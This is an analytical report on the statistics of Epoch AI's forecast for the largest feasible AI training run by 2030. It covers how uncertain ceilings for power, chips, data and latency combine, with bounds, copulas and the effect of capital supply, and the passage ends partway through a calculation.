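Epoch AI published an 80% interval for each ceiling, which is enough to fit a lognormal distribution. The median is the interval's midpoint on a log scale, and the spread is the standard deviation of the base-10 logarithm. In a normal distribution, an 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations on each side of the median, so the spread is the interval's width in powers of ten divided by 2.56. The power interval, 2e28 to 2e30, is two powers of ten wide, so its spread is 0.78. The power ceiling therefore has about a two-thirds chance of being within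 a factor of six of its median.

The table gives the fitted medians and spreads, and the chance that each ceiling exceeds 1e29 and 2e29. These figures, and all other results derived from the fit, are this report's own calculations.

| Ceiling | Median | Spread | Chance of clearing 1e29 | Chance of clearing 2e29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2.0e29 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Chips | 7.1e29 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
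| Data | 3.5e30 | 1.37 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Latency | 1.7e31 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All four, if independent | | | 0.51 | 0.32 |

In the first entry for power, for example, a run of 1e29 is half the median. That puts it 0.30 powers of ten, or 0.39 standard deviations, below the median, and 65% of a normal distribution lies above that point.

The probabilities that each of the four ceilings exceeds 1e29 multiply to 0.51, so the median of the minimum is about 1.0e29. That is half the smallest median, 2e29, a difference of about six months if training compute grows fourfold a year. The probability that a run of 2e29 is feasible is only about one in three.

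With power as the only ceiling, the median is 2.0e29. Adding the chip ceiling lowers the median of the minimum to 1.4e29, and adding the data ceiling lowers it further, to 1.0e29. Adding the latency ceiling makes no visible difference.

The 80% interval for the minimum is about 1.2e28 to 6e29. Compared with the interval for power alone, the bottom is lower by a factor of less than two and the top by a factor of more than three. The top falls more because the largest feasible run can be very large only if every ceiling is high, while one low ceiling is enough to make it small.

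Epoch AI wrote that runs of 2e29 "will likely be feasible", which is hard to reconcile with a one-in-three chance. Some of the gap comes from the independence assumption, because Epoch AI's model links several inputs. Epoch AI also described its supply estimates as conservative, and if its intervals are too low as a whole, all the probabilities in the table are too low as well. But Epoch AI may also have based its wording on the power ceiling alone, which gives an even chance or slightly better, without lowering the probability for the other three ceilings.

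The choice of a lognormal affects the 0.65 for power but not the 0.90 for chips. The chip figure is the same under any curve that matches Epoch AI's published 10th percentile, which is 1e29. For power, 1e29 lies between the 10th percentile and the median, so the figure depends on the curve's shape.

One step in Epoch AI's model takes a maximum instead of a minimum. A developer can train on one large campus or across many sites and would choose whichever allows the larger run, so the model uses the larger of the two in each simulated future. By the reverse of the earlier argument, the median of the larger of two quantities is never below the larger median. The single-campus option seems to add little, however. The published power range is 2e28 to 2e30 both before and after this step, probably because a single campus could support only 1e28 to 3e29, and Epoch AI assumed that campuses would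 tend to be large in the same futures in which total capacity grew quickly.

### How often each ceiling binds

Power is the most likely ceiling to bind, but it is far from certain to do so. To find how often data binds, take each possible level in turn and multiply the chance that the data ceiling falls there by the chance that the other three are above it. Adding up the results over all levels gives the share of futures in which data sets the limit. The same calculation for each ceiling gives these shares:

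| Ceiling | Share of futures in which it binds | Median run when it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 59% | 9e28 |
| Chips | 23% | 1.9e29 |
| Data | 17% | 6e28 |
| Latency | under 1% | – |

Data is the lowest ceiling almost as often as chips are, even though its median is five times the median for chips and 17 times the median for power. This is because data has a wide spread. Its median is 1.24 powers of ten above power's median of 2e29, which is less than its spread of 1.37, so it has an 18% chance of falling below 2e29. Latency has a higher median and a much smaller spread, and would have to fall more than three spreads to reach the same level.

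Data-limited futures also tend to have the smallest runs, because the data ceiling is usually the lowest of the four only when it is very low. That makes the bottom of Epoch AI's data range, 6e28, important to the forecast. It is close to the 7.5e28 for web text alone, so it corresponds to other media adding almost nothing or developers having to discard most of what they collect.

The 17% may be too high, because the range doesn't allow for synthetic data or reinforcement learning. Mixture-of-experts models could instead make it too low by reducing the data ceiling. If they cut that ceiling tenfold, its median would be 3.5e29, still higher than the median for power. A forecast based on the smallest median would therefore not change, but the median of the minimum would fall from 1.0e29 to about 6e28 (calculated here).

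Project planners call such a share a "criticality index". Van Slyke used the term for the probability that an activity turns out to be on a project's longest chain of dependent tasks, which determines the finishing date. He thought it a better guide for managers than the usual practice of naming one chain in advance. Estimating it by simulation also takes little computation. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws, and he calculated that about 10,000 draws are enough to estimate an index to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

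Sullivan and Hayya (1978), in *Alternatives to PERT for stochastic network analysis*, recommend giving the most attention to the activities with the highest index. The equivalent for training runs is to ask how much extra supply of each input would raise the minimum. Doubling the power ceiling in every future would raise the median of the minimum from 1.0e29 to 1.5e29. Doubling the chip ceiling would raise it to 1.2e29, and doubling the data ceiling to 1.1e29 (all calculated here). Doubling power would double the largest feasible run for a developer who knows that power is the bottleneck, as long as the other inputs allow it, but a forecaster who only thinks so would raise the median by about half.

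### Near-ties

How far the minimum falls below the smallest median depends mostly on whether other ceilings are close to the lowest one. The extreme case is a tie. Suppose several independent ceilings all have the same median and the same spread as power, 0.78. The typical minimum, measured by its geometric mean (the average taken on a logarithmic scale), is then this fraction of one ceiling's median (calculated here):

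| Number of equal ceilings | Typical minimum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.16 |

Adding the second ceiling lowers the forecast the most, by almost two-thirds, even though its median is the same as the first ceiling's.

For ceilings that aren't equal there is an exact formula. Clark (1961), in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*, worked out the average of the larger of two quantities that follow bell curves, whatever their averages and spreads. Earlier tables covered only independent quantities with identical averages and spreads. Reversing the signs gives the smaller of the two. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the logarithms of two median ceilings and σ₁ and σ₂ their spreads. If the ceilings are independent,

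average log of the minimum = μ₁ Φ(α) + μ₂ Φ(−α) − a φ(α),

where a = √(σ₁² + σ₂²) and α = (μ₂ − μ₁) / a. Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the share of its area to the left of a point. Φ(α) is also the chance that the first ceiling is the lower one. The first two terms therefore average the two medians, weighted by how often each ceiling binds, and the last term subtracts a correction for the fact that a ceiling usually binds when it has come out low.

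For power and chips, a is 1.02 and α is 0.54. Power is the lower ceiling in 70% of futures. The first two terms sum to 29.46, and subtracting the correction of 0.35 leaves 29.11, the base-10 logarithm of a typical minimum of 1.3e29 (calculated here).

The formula also shows how quickly a second ceiling stops mattering as it moves away. With a spread of 0.78 for both, the typical minimum changes as follows (calculated here):

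| Median of the higher ceiling | Typical minimum, as a fraction of the lower median |
|---|---|
| Equal to the lower | 0.36 |
| 3 times the lower | 0.57 |
| 10 times the lower | 0.78 |
| 100 times the lower | 0.97 |

A second ceiling with a median ten times the lower median still reduces the forecast by about a fifth. With ranges this wide, a forecaster can safely ignore a second ceiling only when its median is around a hundred times the lower one.

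How much a second ceiling lowers the typical minimum depends on its spread as well as its median. Combining power with chips alone gives a typical minimum of 0.64 times the power median. Combining power with data alone also gives 0.64, even though data's median is five times higher than that of chips, because the estimate for data has a wider range.

Clark had no exact formula of this kind for more than two quantities. He approximated the answer by repeating the two-quantity calculation, first on one pair, then on that result and the next quantity, and so on. The four-ceiling example above needed no such approximation because its ceilings are independent, so the product rule applies.

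Near-ties also limit how much the forecast rises when estimates of the ceilings rise. With the updated middle values of 7e29 for power and 1.5e30 for chips, and the spreads and everything else unchanged, the median of the minimum rises to about 2.5e29, and the chance that a run of 2e29 is feasible rises from about a third to 56% (calculated here). The smallest median grows by a factor of 3.5, but the median of the minimum grows by a factor of only about 2.4, so the ratio between them rises from two to nearly three. This happens because the chip ceiling is now closer to the power ceiling, and both are closer to the data ceiling, so extra power more often goes unused because something else sets the limit.

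### Merge bias in project schedules

Project planners met the same problem in the 1960s, but with a maximum instead of a minimum, because a project finishes when its slowest chain of activities finishes. In PERT (Program Evaluation and Review Technique), which the US Navy developed in 1957 and 1958, a planner assigns each activity its expected duration, finds the longest path through the network of activities, and takes the length of that path as the expected duration of the project. This is the same shortcut as taking the smallest median. The planner decides in advance which path will be the longest and ignores the chance that another will turn out to be longer.

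The resulting completion date is always too early, because a parallel path that finishes early doesn't speed up the project, but one that finishes late delays it. Planners call this merge bias, since the delay appears where parallel paths merge. A compute forecast with the same flaw overestimates the largest feasible run.

In *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions* (1964), MacCrimmon and Ryavec set out to measure the size and direction of PERT's errors. Sullivan and Hayya report that MacCrimmon and Ryavec found PERT could misstate a project's expected duration by as much as 33% in extreme cases, but by less than 5 or 10% in realistic ones. Other researchers produced examples with larger errors, including one with a bias of 172%.

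A forecast that is twice too high looks extreme by these standards, mostly because training ceilings have a much wider spread than project durations. Suppose a project has two independent paths that each take 100 days on average, with a standard deviation of 10 days. Clark's formula gives an average project duration of 105.6 days, so the planner's answer of 100 days is only about 5% too low (calculated here). The durations on a path add up, and an overrun in one activity often cancels an early finish in another. The inputs to a training ceiling multiply, and several of them are uncertain by large factors, so the same formula lowers the forecast by almost two-thirds when two power-like ceilings are equal.

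Project schedules with wide uncertainty have the same problem. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* describes a project with a very large bias in its calculated completion time, and attributes such errors to parallel paths with similar averages and large variances. Under those conditions, a manager can believe the chances of finishing on time are very good when they are very poor.

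The shortcut survived the criticism because it was quick. In 1963 Van Slyke called it extremely simple and rapid, and expected any much better method to take considerably more computing time. Fifteen years later, Sullivan and Hayya found that PERT still dominated the textbooks, although computers had become far cheaper. *PERT Completion Times Revisited* likewise criticizes most introductory treatments for mentioning the bias and then moving quickly to the standard approximations, even though simulation is clearly the best method. It also identifies using the wrong distribution for each activity as a source of error. The same error could affect the ceilings, since nobody has observed the distribution of a 2030 power supply.

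Van Slyke also warned that when there are enough alternative paths, the errors add up even if each path has only a small chance of becoming the longest. GAO gives an example from the US Coast Guard's third National Security Cutter. In early 2011 the shipbuilder's schedule still had 3,920 activities to complete, and the programme had listed a single risk. The milestone that worried officials most depended on 57 earlier activities. If each had an independent 99% chance of being on time, the chance of all 57 being on time would be only 56% (calculated here).

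Epoch AI's forecast has only four ceilings, and one of them hardly matters. Including an input that the forecast leaves out could lower the minimum but not raise it. For example, a fifth independent ceiling with a 90% chance of exceeding 1e29, the same as chips, would reduce the chance that a run of that size is feasible from 51% to 46% (calculated here).

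## What changes when the ceilings rise and fall together?

Multiplying the separate chances, which gave a median of 1.0e29 FLOP for the largest feasible run, is correct only if the ceilings are independent. They probably aren't, because a world that builds AI chips quickly is likely to build data centres quickly too. If power and chips tend to run short in the same futures, fewer futures have a shortage of either. The median for the largest feasible run therefore rises, even though the range for each ceiling stays the same. All the combined figures below are this report's own calculations from lognormal curves fitted to Epoch AI's ranges.

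Under perfect dependence, all four ceilings sit at the same percentile as one another in any given future. In the median future, the ceilings are 2e29 for power, 7e29 for chips, 3.5e30 for data and 1.7e31 for latency, so the minimum is 2e29. All four are lower in worse futures and higher in better ones, so the median of the minimum is also 2e29, exactly the minimum of the medians. The same reasoning holds at every other percentile, so the 80% interval of the minimum runs from 2e28 to 2e30, the same as for power alone. A reader can safely take the lowest row of a list of bottlenecks as the forecast for every percentile only if dependence is perfect.

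### Limits that hold for any dependence

Nobody knows the true dependence between the ceilings, but simple arithmetic limits how much it can matter. The limits are called the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, after the mathematicians Maurice Fréchet and Wassily Hoeffding. They use only the chance that each ceiling, taken alone, falls short of a given level L:

P(all ceilings > L) ≤ the smallest of the separate chances of exceeding L

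P(all ceilings > L) ≥ 1 − (the sum of the separate chances of falling short).

For a run of 2e29, power falls short in 50% of futures, chips in 20.4%, data in 18.4% and latency in 0.1%. If these shortages overlap as much as possible, every future with any other shortage also has too little power, so the run is feasible in 50% of futures. If the shortages never overlap, they cover 89% of futures and the run is feasible in only 11%. Assuming independence gave 32%, which is between the two.

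The same reasoning bounds the median of the minimum. At 8e28, power has a 30.5% chance of falling short, chips 7.7% and data 11.7%, which add up to about half. So even if the shortages never overlap, a run of 8e28 is feasible in about half of futures. The median is therefore between 8e28 and 2e29, however the ceilings depend on each other.

| | Least favourable dependence | Independent | Perfect dependence |
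|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile of the minimum | 1.2e28 | 1.2e28 | 2e28 |
| Median of the minimum | 8e28 | 1.0e29 | 2e29 |
| 90th percentile of the minimum | 2e29 | 6e29 | 2e30 |
| Chance of clearing 1e29 | 42% | 51% | 65% |
| Chance of clearing 2e29 | 11% | 32% | 50% |

A single pattern of dependence produces the whole first column. Under this pattern, at most one ceiling is below about 2e29 in any possible future, so shortages don't overlap at lower levels either.

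Dependence between the ceilings can shift the forecast's 90th percentile by a factor of ten, but its 10th percentile by less than a factor of two. The separate ranges for each ceiling mostly determine the low end, while the high end depends heavily on whether a high power ceiling tends to come with high ceilings elsewhere.

The 50% in the last row matters for Epoch AI's statement that runs of 2e29 will likely be feasible, because no assumption about dependence can raise the chance above 50% while the median power ceiling stays at 2e29. Raising that median to 2.4e29, which is what 8 GW gives in a six-month run, raises the limit to about 54%. A forecaster who thinks the run is more likely than that has to believe the power range is too low, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests it is. With the updated middle values of 7e29 for power and 1.5e30 for chips, the chance that a 2e29 run is feasible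 is between 48% and 76%.

The updated median of the minimum is between 1.9e29 and 7e29. The upper limit is 3.7 times the lower one, up from 2.5 times before the update, so the dependence between the ceilings matters more now that they are closer together.

### Slepian's inequality

The bounds cover every possible dependence, including odd ones where a shortage of chips guarantees plenty of power. For quantities that follow bell curves, David Slepian proved more specifically that the chance that all of them clear their thresholds never falls when the correlations between them rise. The result comes from *The One-Sided Barrier Problem for Gaussian Noise* (1962), which concerns the probability that a randomly fluctuating signal stays at or above zero throughout a period of time. This is the probability that the signal's minimum is at least zero, so Slepian was also working on a minimum, taken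 over moments in time instead of scarce inputs.

Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Comparison*, gives the modern statement. Take two sets of normally distributed quantities, X₁ to Xₙ and Y₁ to Yₙ, all with an average of zero. Each Y has the same spread as the matching X, but every pair of Ys is at least as strongly correlated as the matching pair of Xs. Then for any thresholds u₁ to uₙ,

P(every X is below its threshold) ≤ P(every Y is below its threshold).

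Bell curves are symmetric, so the inequality also holds with "above" in place of "below". It applies to the ceilings once we take the logarithm of each one and subtract the logarithm of its median, so that each has an average of zero. The thresholds can differ, as they must here because a run of 2e29 is at the median for power but far below it for latency. Raising any correlation between two ceilings, without lowering another, therefore never reduces the chance that a run of a given size is feasible. This holds for every size, so every percentile of the minimum rises or stays the same.

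This happens because the inputs are complements. Nobel derives the inequality from a formula for how the average of a function changes as one set of correlations gradually becomes another. The change depends on whether an increase in one quantity has a bigger effect when another quantity is high. For training runs it does, because extra power makes a run feasible only if there are enough chips to use it. Positive correlation makes high power and high chip supply more likely to occur together, when each has the largest effect.

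The inequality requires the spread of each quantity to stay the same. The spread does stay the same when a forecaster changes only the correlations between finished ceilings, but it may change when the forecaster correlates the inputs to a single ceiling, such as the amount of power and the length of the run. Epoch AI's model includes some correlations between inputs.

### Correlation in Clark's formula

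Slepian's inequality gives the direction but not the size of the change. For two ceilings, Clark's 1961 formula gives the size, because he worked it out for correlated quantities as well as independent ones. Only one term changes. With a correlation of ρ between the logarithms of the two ceilings,

a = √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

Here, a is the spread of the gap between the two logarithms. When both ceilings rise together, their shared movement cancels out of the gap, so a gets smaller. The rest of the formula stays the same.

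Power and chips have spreads of 0.78 and 0.66 powers of ten, and their medians are 0.55 apart. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.5 reduces a, the spread of the difference between the two ceilings, from 1.02 to 0.73. This raises α, the distance between the medians divided by a, from 0.54 to 0.75, so power is the lower ceiling in 77% of futures. The weighted average of the medians is 29.425, and subtracting the correction of 0.219 gives 29.206, or a typical minimum of 1.6e29.

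| Correlation between power and chips | Share of futures in which power is lower | Geometric mean of the minimum | Spread of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 67% | 1.1e29 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 70% | 1.3e29 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 77% | 1.6e29 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 2.0e29 | 0.77 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the chip ceiling has almost no effect on the typical minimum. Chips still limit the run in 5% of futures, but usually by a small amount, because when the chip ceiling is low, the power ceiling is nearly always low too.

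Correlation raises the forecast but also makes it less certain, as the last column shows. The spread grows because futures with one low ceiling and one high one, many of which would have given a middling result, become rarer. At a correlation of 0.9, the spread of the minimum is almost the same as that of power alone.

With data and latency included as ceilings independent of everything else, a correlation of 0.5 between power and chips raises the median of the minimum to about 1.2e29, from 1.0e29 under full independence. The chance of the minimum exceeding 2e29 rises from 32% to 37%. The change is modest partly because the data ceiling, which this correlation does not involve, still has an 18% chance of falling below 2e29.

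A correlation that includes data has a larger effect. Nobel gives a simple recipe for it. Draw one bell-curve number U for the state of the whole world and one more number Uᵢ for each ceiling, and then set

Xᵢ = √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) Uᵢ.

Any two of the Xs have a correlation of ρ because they share the part that comes from U. At ρ = 0.5, half of each ceiling's variance comes from the shared part and half is its own. Using this correlation for all four ceilings gives a median of about 1.5e29 and a 43% chance of exceeding 2e29. So linking data to the other ceilings would shift the forecast further, by about as much as linking power to chips does. But a link to data is less plausible, because there is no obvious reason a world with more power stations would also have more usable text and video.

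### How Epoch AI joins its inputs

Epoch AI set correlations between the inputs to the ceilings, such as growth rates and run length, rather than between the ceilings themselves, and used a Gaussian copula to apply them. A copula joins separate distributions into one joint distribution without changing any of them. The Gaussian version takes its pattern of dependence from correlated bell curves and works in three steps.

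First, the computer draws a set of correlated normal numbers. Suppose growth in US data-centre power and growth in chip production have a correlation of 0.5, and Nobel's recipe produces a shared number of 1.2 and individual numbers of −0.4 for power and 0.8 for chips. The correlated numbers are then 0.57 and 1.41. Second, the computer converts these to percentiles, the 71st for power growth and the 92nd for chip growth. Third, it looks up each percentile in that input's own distribution. Epoch AI's range for power growth is 10 to 30% a year with a central estimate of 15%, and its range for growth in chip production is 30 to 100%. In this simulated future, power therefore grows by roughly 20% a year and chip production by a little over 100%.

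Only the percentiles pass from the second step to the third, so each input can have a distribution of any shape. When a Gaussian copula joins the ceilings, the chance that all of them exceed a run of a given size depends only on the run's percentile in each ceiling's distribution and on the correlations. Slepian's inequality therefore also applies to skewed quantities joined this way.

Epoch AI states its correlations as Spearman's rho, which measures how closely the rankings of two quantities agree. Rho is 1 if ranking the possible futures by power growth gives the same order as ranking them by chip growth, whatever the growth rates are. A rho of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52 between the normally distributed numbers in the first step, so the two measures are nearly interchangeable here.

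The model has nine correlations:

| Pair of inputs | Spearman's rho | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Power capacity growth and chip production growth | 0.5 | Between power and chips |
| Power capacity growth and largest campus | 0.5 | Within power |
| Power capacity growth and bandwidth between sites | 0.3 | Within power |
| Run length and power capacity growth | 0.5 | Within power, and between power and chips |
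| Run length and chip production growth | 0.5 | Within chips, and between power and chips |
| Run length and chip efficiency growth | −0.7 | Mainly within power |
| Text stock and image stock | 0.7 | Within data |
| Image stock and video stock | 0.7 | Within data |
| Video stock and text stock | 0.7 | Within data |

Only the first of these directly links a cause of one ceiling to a cause of another. No entry links data to power or chips, so the model treats the data ceiling as independent of both.

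Correlations within a ceiling can have the opposite effect on the forecast from correlations between ceilings. For example, if the stocks of text, image and video data were independent, an overestimate of one would often offset an underestimate of another. With a rho of 0.7 between each pair, the estimates tend to be too high or too low together. For three stocks of equal size and uncertainty, this makes the total about 55% more uncertain than it would be under independence, and the data ceiling depends on the square of the total. A wider range for the data ceiling means more futures in which it is very low, which pulls down the median of the minimum. The effect of positive correlations on the forecast therefore depends on which quantities they link.

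The two links within power have smaller effects. The link with bandwidth raises the power ceiling slightly because a spread-out run needs both electricity and bandwidth. The link with campus size lowers it slightly because being able to choose between one campus and many sites helps less when both options tend to be good or bad in the same futures.

### Shared inputs

Besides the listed correlations, the model links the power and chip ceilings by using some of the same inputs for both. Run length multiplies both ceilings, because a developer with a fixed amount of power or a fixed number of chips can do twice as much computing in twice the time. Both ceilings also depend on the share of the total that one run can use, which Epoch AI puts at 16 to 40%.

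If each simulated future uses a single value for each of these two inputs, they alone give the ceilings a correlation of about 0.17. Adding the links between the growth rates and between those rates and run length raises it to between 0.5 and 0.65, depending on how much of each ceiling's uncertainty comes from its growth rate. A correlation of 0.5 between power and chips is therefore a reasonable summary of Epoch AI's model. It produces the 1.2e29 median and 37% chance reported above.

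Shared inputs can't change which ceiling binds. If the run length is T, the power ceiling is T times something and the chip ceiling is T times something else, so

min(power ceiling, chip ceiling) = T × min(the two ceilings for a run of one month).

A longer run raises both ceilings by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. The same cancellation reduces a in Clark's formula.

### The sign of the run-length correlations

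Two of the nine correlations seem to have the wrong sign. Run length has a rho of +0.5 with both growth in power capacity and growth in chip production. Epoch AI argues that if power is a large constraint, people will want to train for longer to get around it, and it makes the same argument for chips. But power and chips are large constraints when their growth is slow. If slow growth leads to longer runs, both correlations should be negative.

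The third run-length correlation is consistent with the reason given for it. Epoch AI expects slow progress in chips to make runs longer, and it sets the correlation between chip progress and run length at a rho of −0.7. When chips improve slowly, a long run leaves its developer less far behind competitors that start later.

The positive signs could still be defensible if a well-funded race to build the largest model produced both fast construction and long runs. But Epoch AI doesn't give that reason, and the argument from scarcity is more natural. Lengthening a run is an established way to reduce power requirements, and Epoch AI describes it as spreading the computation over more time.

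The published ranges give a rough test of whether the simulation used a positive or negative correlation between chip count and run length. Epoch AI's range for the number of chips in one run is 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents, a factor of 20. Run length varies from 2 to 9 months, a factor of 4.5. The chip ceiling combines the two, so its range should be wider if they rise and fall together than if they offset each other.

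| Ceiling | Range before run length | With rho of −0.5 | Independent | With rho of +0.5 | Published range in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 20-fold | 13-fold | 29-fold | 53-fold | 50-fold |
| Power | 22-fold | 15-fold | 32-fold | 59-fold | 100-fold |

For chips, the positive sign reproduces the published range almost exactly. The negative sign would make the range in FLOP narrower than the range in chips, but the published one is more than twice as wide. The published power range is wider than any of the calculated ones because it also includes uncertainty about energy efficiency, but it too is furthest from the result for the negative sign. The calculation is crude because it assigns the whole correlation to the supply of chips or power, although the model applies it only to their growth rates, and because the published endpoints are rounded. Rounding could explain the difference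 between 29-fold and 50-fold, but not the difference between 13-fold and 50-fold. The simulation therefore very probably used the positive sign in the table, even though the reasons given beside it support a negative one.

The sign of the correlation barely changes the centre of the forecast. Run length multiplies the power and chip ceilings equally, so the logarithm of the lower ceiling is the logarithm of run length plus a term that does not contain run length. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the parts are correlated, so the typical value of the lower ceiling is the same with either sign.

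The sign does change the spread. With the positive sign, futures with plenty of power and chips also have long runs, and futures with little of either have short ones, so the 80% interval for the lower of the two ceilings covers a factor of about 70. With the negative sign, developers make up for scarce hardware by training longer, and the factor falls to about 25. If Epoch AI's stated reasoning is right, its ranges for power and chips are too wide. The bottom of the power range, 2e28, would be too low because it combines little power with a short run, even though a developer short of power would have the strongest reason to keep training.

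In a later analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the longest training run worth attempting is about 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months, assuming threefold algorithmic progress and a 1.35-fold improvement in hardware price-performance each year. Run lengths were growing by a factor of 1.4 a year and would reach that limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. If most frontier runs are already at the limit by 2030, the pace of progress would determine their length, and scarcity would have less influence. The sign of the correlation would also matter less because the range of run lengths is narrower. If 6.1 to 14.2 months is treated as a 90% interval, the chip ceiling would span a factor of about 15 with a rho of −0.5 and about 29 with +0.5, instead of 13 and 53.

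### Extreme futures

A weakness of the Gaussian copula is that it makes two quantities almost independent in their extremes, even when they are correlated overall. Suppose power and chips have a correlation of 0.5 and the power ceiling falls in its worst 10% of outcomes. The chance that the chip ceiling is also in its worst 10% is then 32%, about three times what it would be if the two were independent. If the power ceiling is in its worst 1%, the chance that the chip ceiling is too is only 13%. As the threshold shrinks further, this chance approaches zero for any correlation below 1.

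Ceilings often move separately in ordinary years but together in a severe shock. The supplies of power and chips normally depend on mostly different things, such as grid connections for power and packaging plants for chips. But a sudden collapse in AI investment would reduce both supplies at once, so their most extreme outcomes would tend to coincide.

A t-copula allows for this. It starts with the same correlated normal numbers but divides all of them by one further random number, drawn separately for each future. Usually this number is close to 1 and has little effect. Occasionally it is small, which moves every quantity in that future far from its median at once. Lowering a setting called the degrees of freedom makes these joint extremes more common. The table uses four degrees of freedom and the same correlation of 0.5.

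| Power ceiling is in its worst | Chance that chips are too: Gaussian copula | Chance that chips are too: t-copula |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 38% |
| 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% |

With the t-copula, the chance levels off near 25% instead of falling to zero. The same percentages apply to the best 10%, 1% and 0.1%, because both copulas treat good and bad extremes alike. That symmetry is questionable, since a collapse in funding can stop several kinds of construction within months, while construction in a boom still has to wait for factories and power lines.

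The choice between the two copulas hardly affects the median forecast. For power and chips alone, the chance that both ceilings exceed 2e29 is about 45% with either copula. The choice also barely affects the low end of the forecast. When the power ceiling is in its lowest 1% of outcomes, it is nearly always the binding ceiling, so a simultaneous chip shortage rarely reduces the largest feasible run further.

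The choice of copula makes little difference to a central estimate for 2030, but it matters when planning for the most extreme scale-up. A run of 1e31 FLOP, fifty times the headline figure, needs both ceilings to be exceptionally high. The chance that power and chips would both allow it is about 0.4% with the Gaussian copula and 0.7% with the t-copula. No data exist to settle the t-copula's degrees of freedom, so it is more useful for testing how far the extremes could move than for estimating them better.

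## How should the supply of capital enter the calculation?

A collapse in AI investment would lower the power and chip ceilings together, but Epoch AI's 2024 model has no variable for capital. Its only stand-in is a correlation of 0.5 between growth in data-centre power and growth in chip production, which links the two inputs without lowering the forecast for either.

A forecaster can treat capital as a fifth ceiling, as a common driver of the existing ceilings, or as a condition on the whole forecast. If capital is a fifth ceiling, the forecast is the largest run that someone could both build and pay for. If it is a common driver, the forecast is the largest run that the physical inputs would allow, accounting for uncertainty about funding. If it is a condition, the forecast is the largest run that the physical inputs would allow, assuming funding holds up.

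### A fifth ceiling

A capital ceiling is the money one developer can spend on a cluster multiplied by the computing each dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that the cluster for a 2e29 FLOP run would cost about $200 billion, assuming that 30 million H100-equivalents work for three months and that chips get 44% faster and 10% more expensive each year. Each dollar then buys 1e18 FLOP, or 2e18 if the run lasts six months. Epoch AI also expects powering the chips to cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030 if developers have to fund the power plants, which would raise the total to about $280 billion (calculated here).

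According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), large technology companies had enough cash to scale up the latest training runs by 100 to 1,000 times, but going further might be harder to finance. The largest runs at the time used about 5e25 FLOP, so the companies could have paid for runs of 5e27 to 5e28 FLOP at 2024 prices. Epoch AI's price assumptions imply that a dollar will buy about five times as much computing by 2030, which raises the range to 2.5e28 to 2.5e29 FLOP (calculated here). Cash reserves alone would therefore pay for a 2e29 FLOP run only if the true figure is near the top of that range.

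Suppose the budget for one cluster has an 80% interval of $50 billion to $1 trillion, a range invented for illustration. For a six-month run, this gives a capital ceiling of 1e29 to 2e30. If this fifth ceiling is independent of the other four, the median of the minimum falls from 1.0e29 to about 9e28, and the chance that a run of 2e29 is feasible falls from 32% to 25% (calculated here).

But this counts some of the risk twice, because the chip ceiling already depends on money. At the same price per chip, the 100 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's median chip forecast would cost about $670 billion. The world's total stock would have to be about 385 million, worth about $2.6 trillion (calculated here). Nobody will build that many chips without buyers, so if capital is scarce, chips will be too. Treating the two as independent risks makes the forecast too low.

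Capital also differs from the other inputs because extra money can buy more of whatever is short, if it arrives early enough. A capital ceiling therefore makes sense for next year, when the supply of chips and power is already largely fixed, but much less sense for a forecast six years ahead.

### A common driver

The alternative is to let capital move the other ceilings. Let K stand for the supply of capital, measured so that it follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Then for each ceiling Cᵢ,

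log Cᵢ = μᵢ + λᵢK + τᵢεᵢ.

Here μᵢ is the centre of the ceiling's distribution, and λᵢ is its loading, or how strongly capital moves the ceiling. The last term is the ceiling's own noise, where εᵢ is another bell-curve number, independent of everything else, and τᵢ is the noise's size. The total spread σᵢ satisfies σᵢ² = λᵢ² + τᵢ², so a forecaster can keep Epoch AI's published ranges and divide each one into a part due to capital and a part due to everything else. The correlation between the logarithms of two ceilings is λᵢλⱼ / (σᵢσⱼ).

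The supply of capital strongly affects the power and chip ceilings, because both depend on finance for building power plants, data centres, packaging lines and chip factories. Loadings of 0.55 for power and 0.47 for chips reproduce the correlation of 0.5. With these loadings, a fall of one standard deviation in capital divides the power ceiling by 3.5 and the chip ceiling by about three (calculated here).

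Data and latency should have much smaller loadings on capital. Developers can pay for licences or generate synthetic text, and Epoch AI estimates that generating the text would roughly double the compute needed to train a model. But money can't add much to the stock of human writing and video. Larger servers and better networks would reduce latency, but only up to a point.

The table sets the loadings for data and latency to zero and shows the forecast at three levels of capital (calculated here).

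| Supply of capital | Median power ceiling | Median chip ceiling | Median of the minimum | Chance of clearing 2e29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 4e28 | 1.8e29 | 3e28 | 4% |
| Median | 2e29 | 7e29 | 1.3e29 | 36% |
| 90th percentile | 1e30 | 2.8e30 | 5e29 | 73% |

The common driver is the best of the three treatments for a 2030 forecast because it applies a shortage of money where it would do damage. Its one flaw is that a boom in K raises the power ceiling by as much as an equally large slump lowers it. In reality, transmission lines take about ten years to complete, new power plants in the US recently waited an average of five years to connect to the grid, and transformers can take two years to arrive. Extra money can't shorten those waits by much, but a lack of money can stop a project within weeks, so a slump is worth modelling separately.

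### Linking the ceilings is not the same as adding a slump

Including capital can raise or lower the forecast, depending on what the forecaster changes. Linking the power and chip ceilings through capital raises the median of the minimum from 1.0e29 to 1.2e29, even though every range stays the same.

A slump that the ranges had left out is different. Suppose there is a 20% chance that investment collapses and both the power and chip ceilings end up ten times lower than they would have been. A run of 7e28 is feasible in 60% of futures without the slump and in 11% of futures with it. The overall chance is

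0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 11% = 50%,

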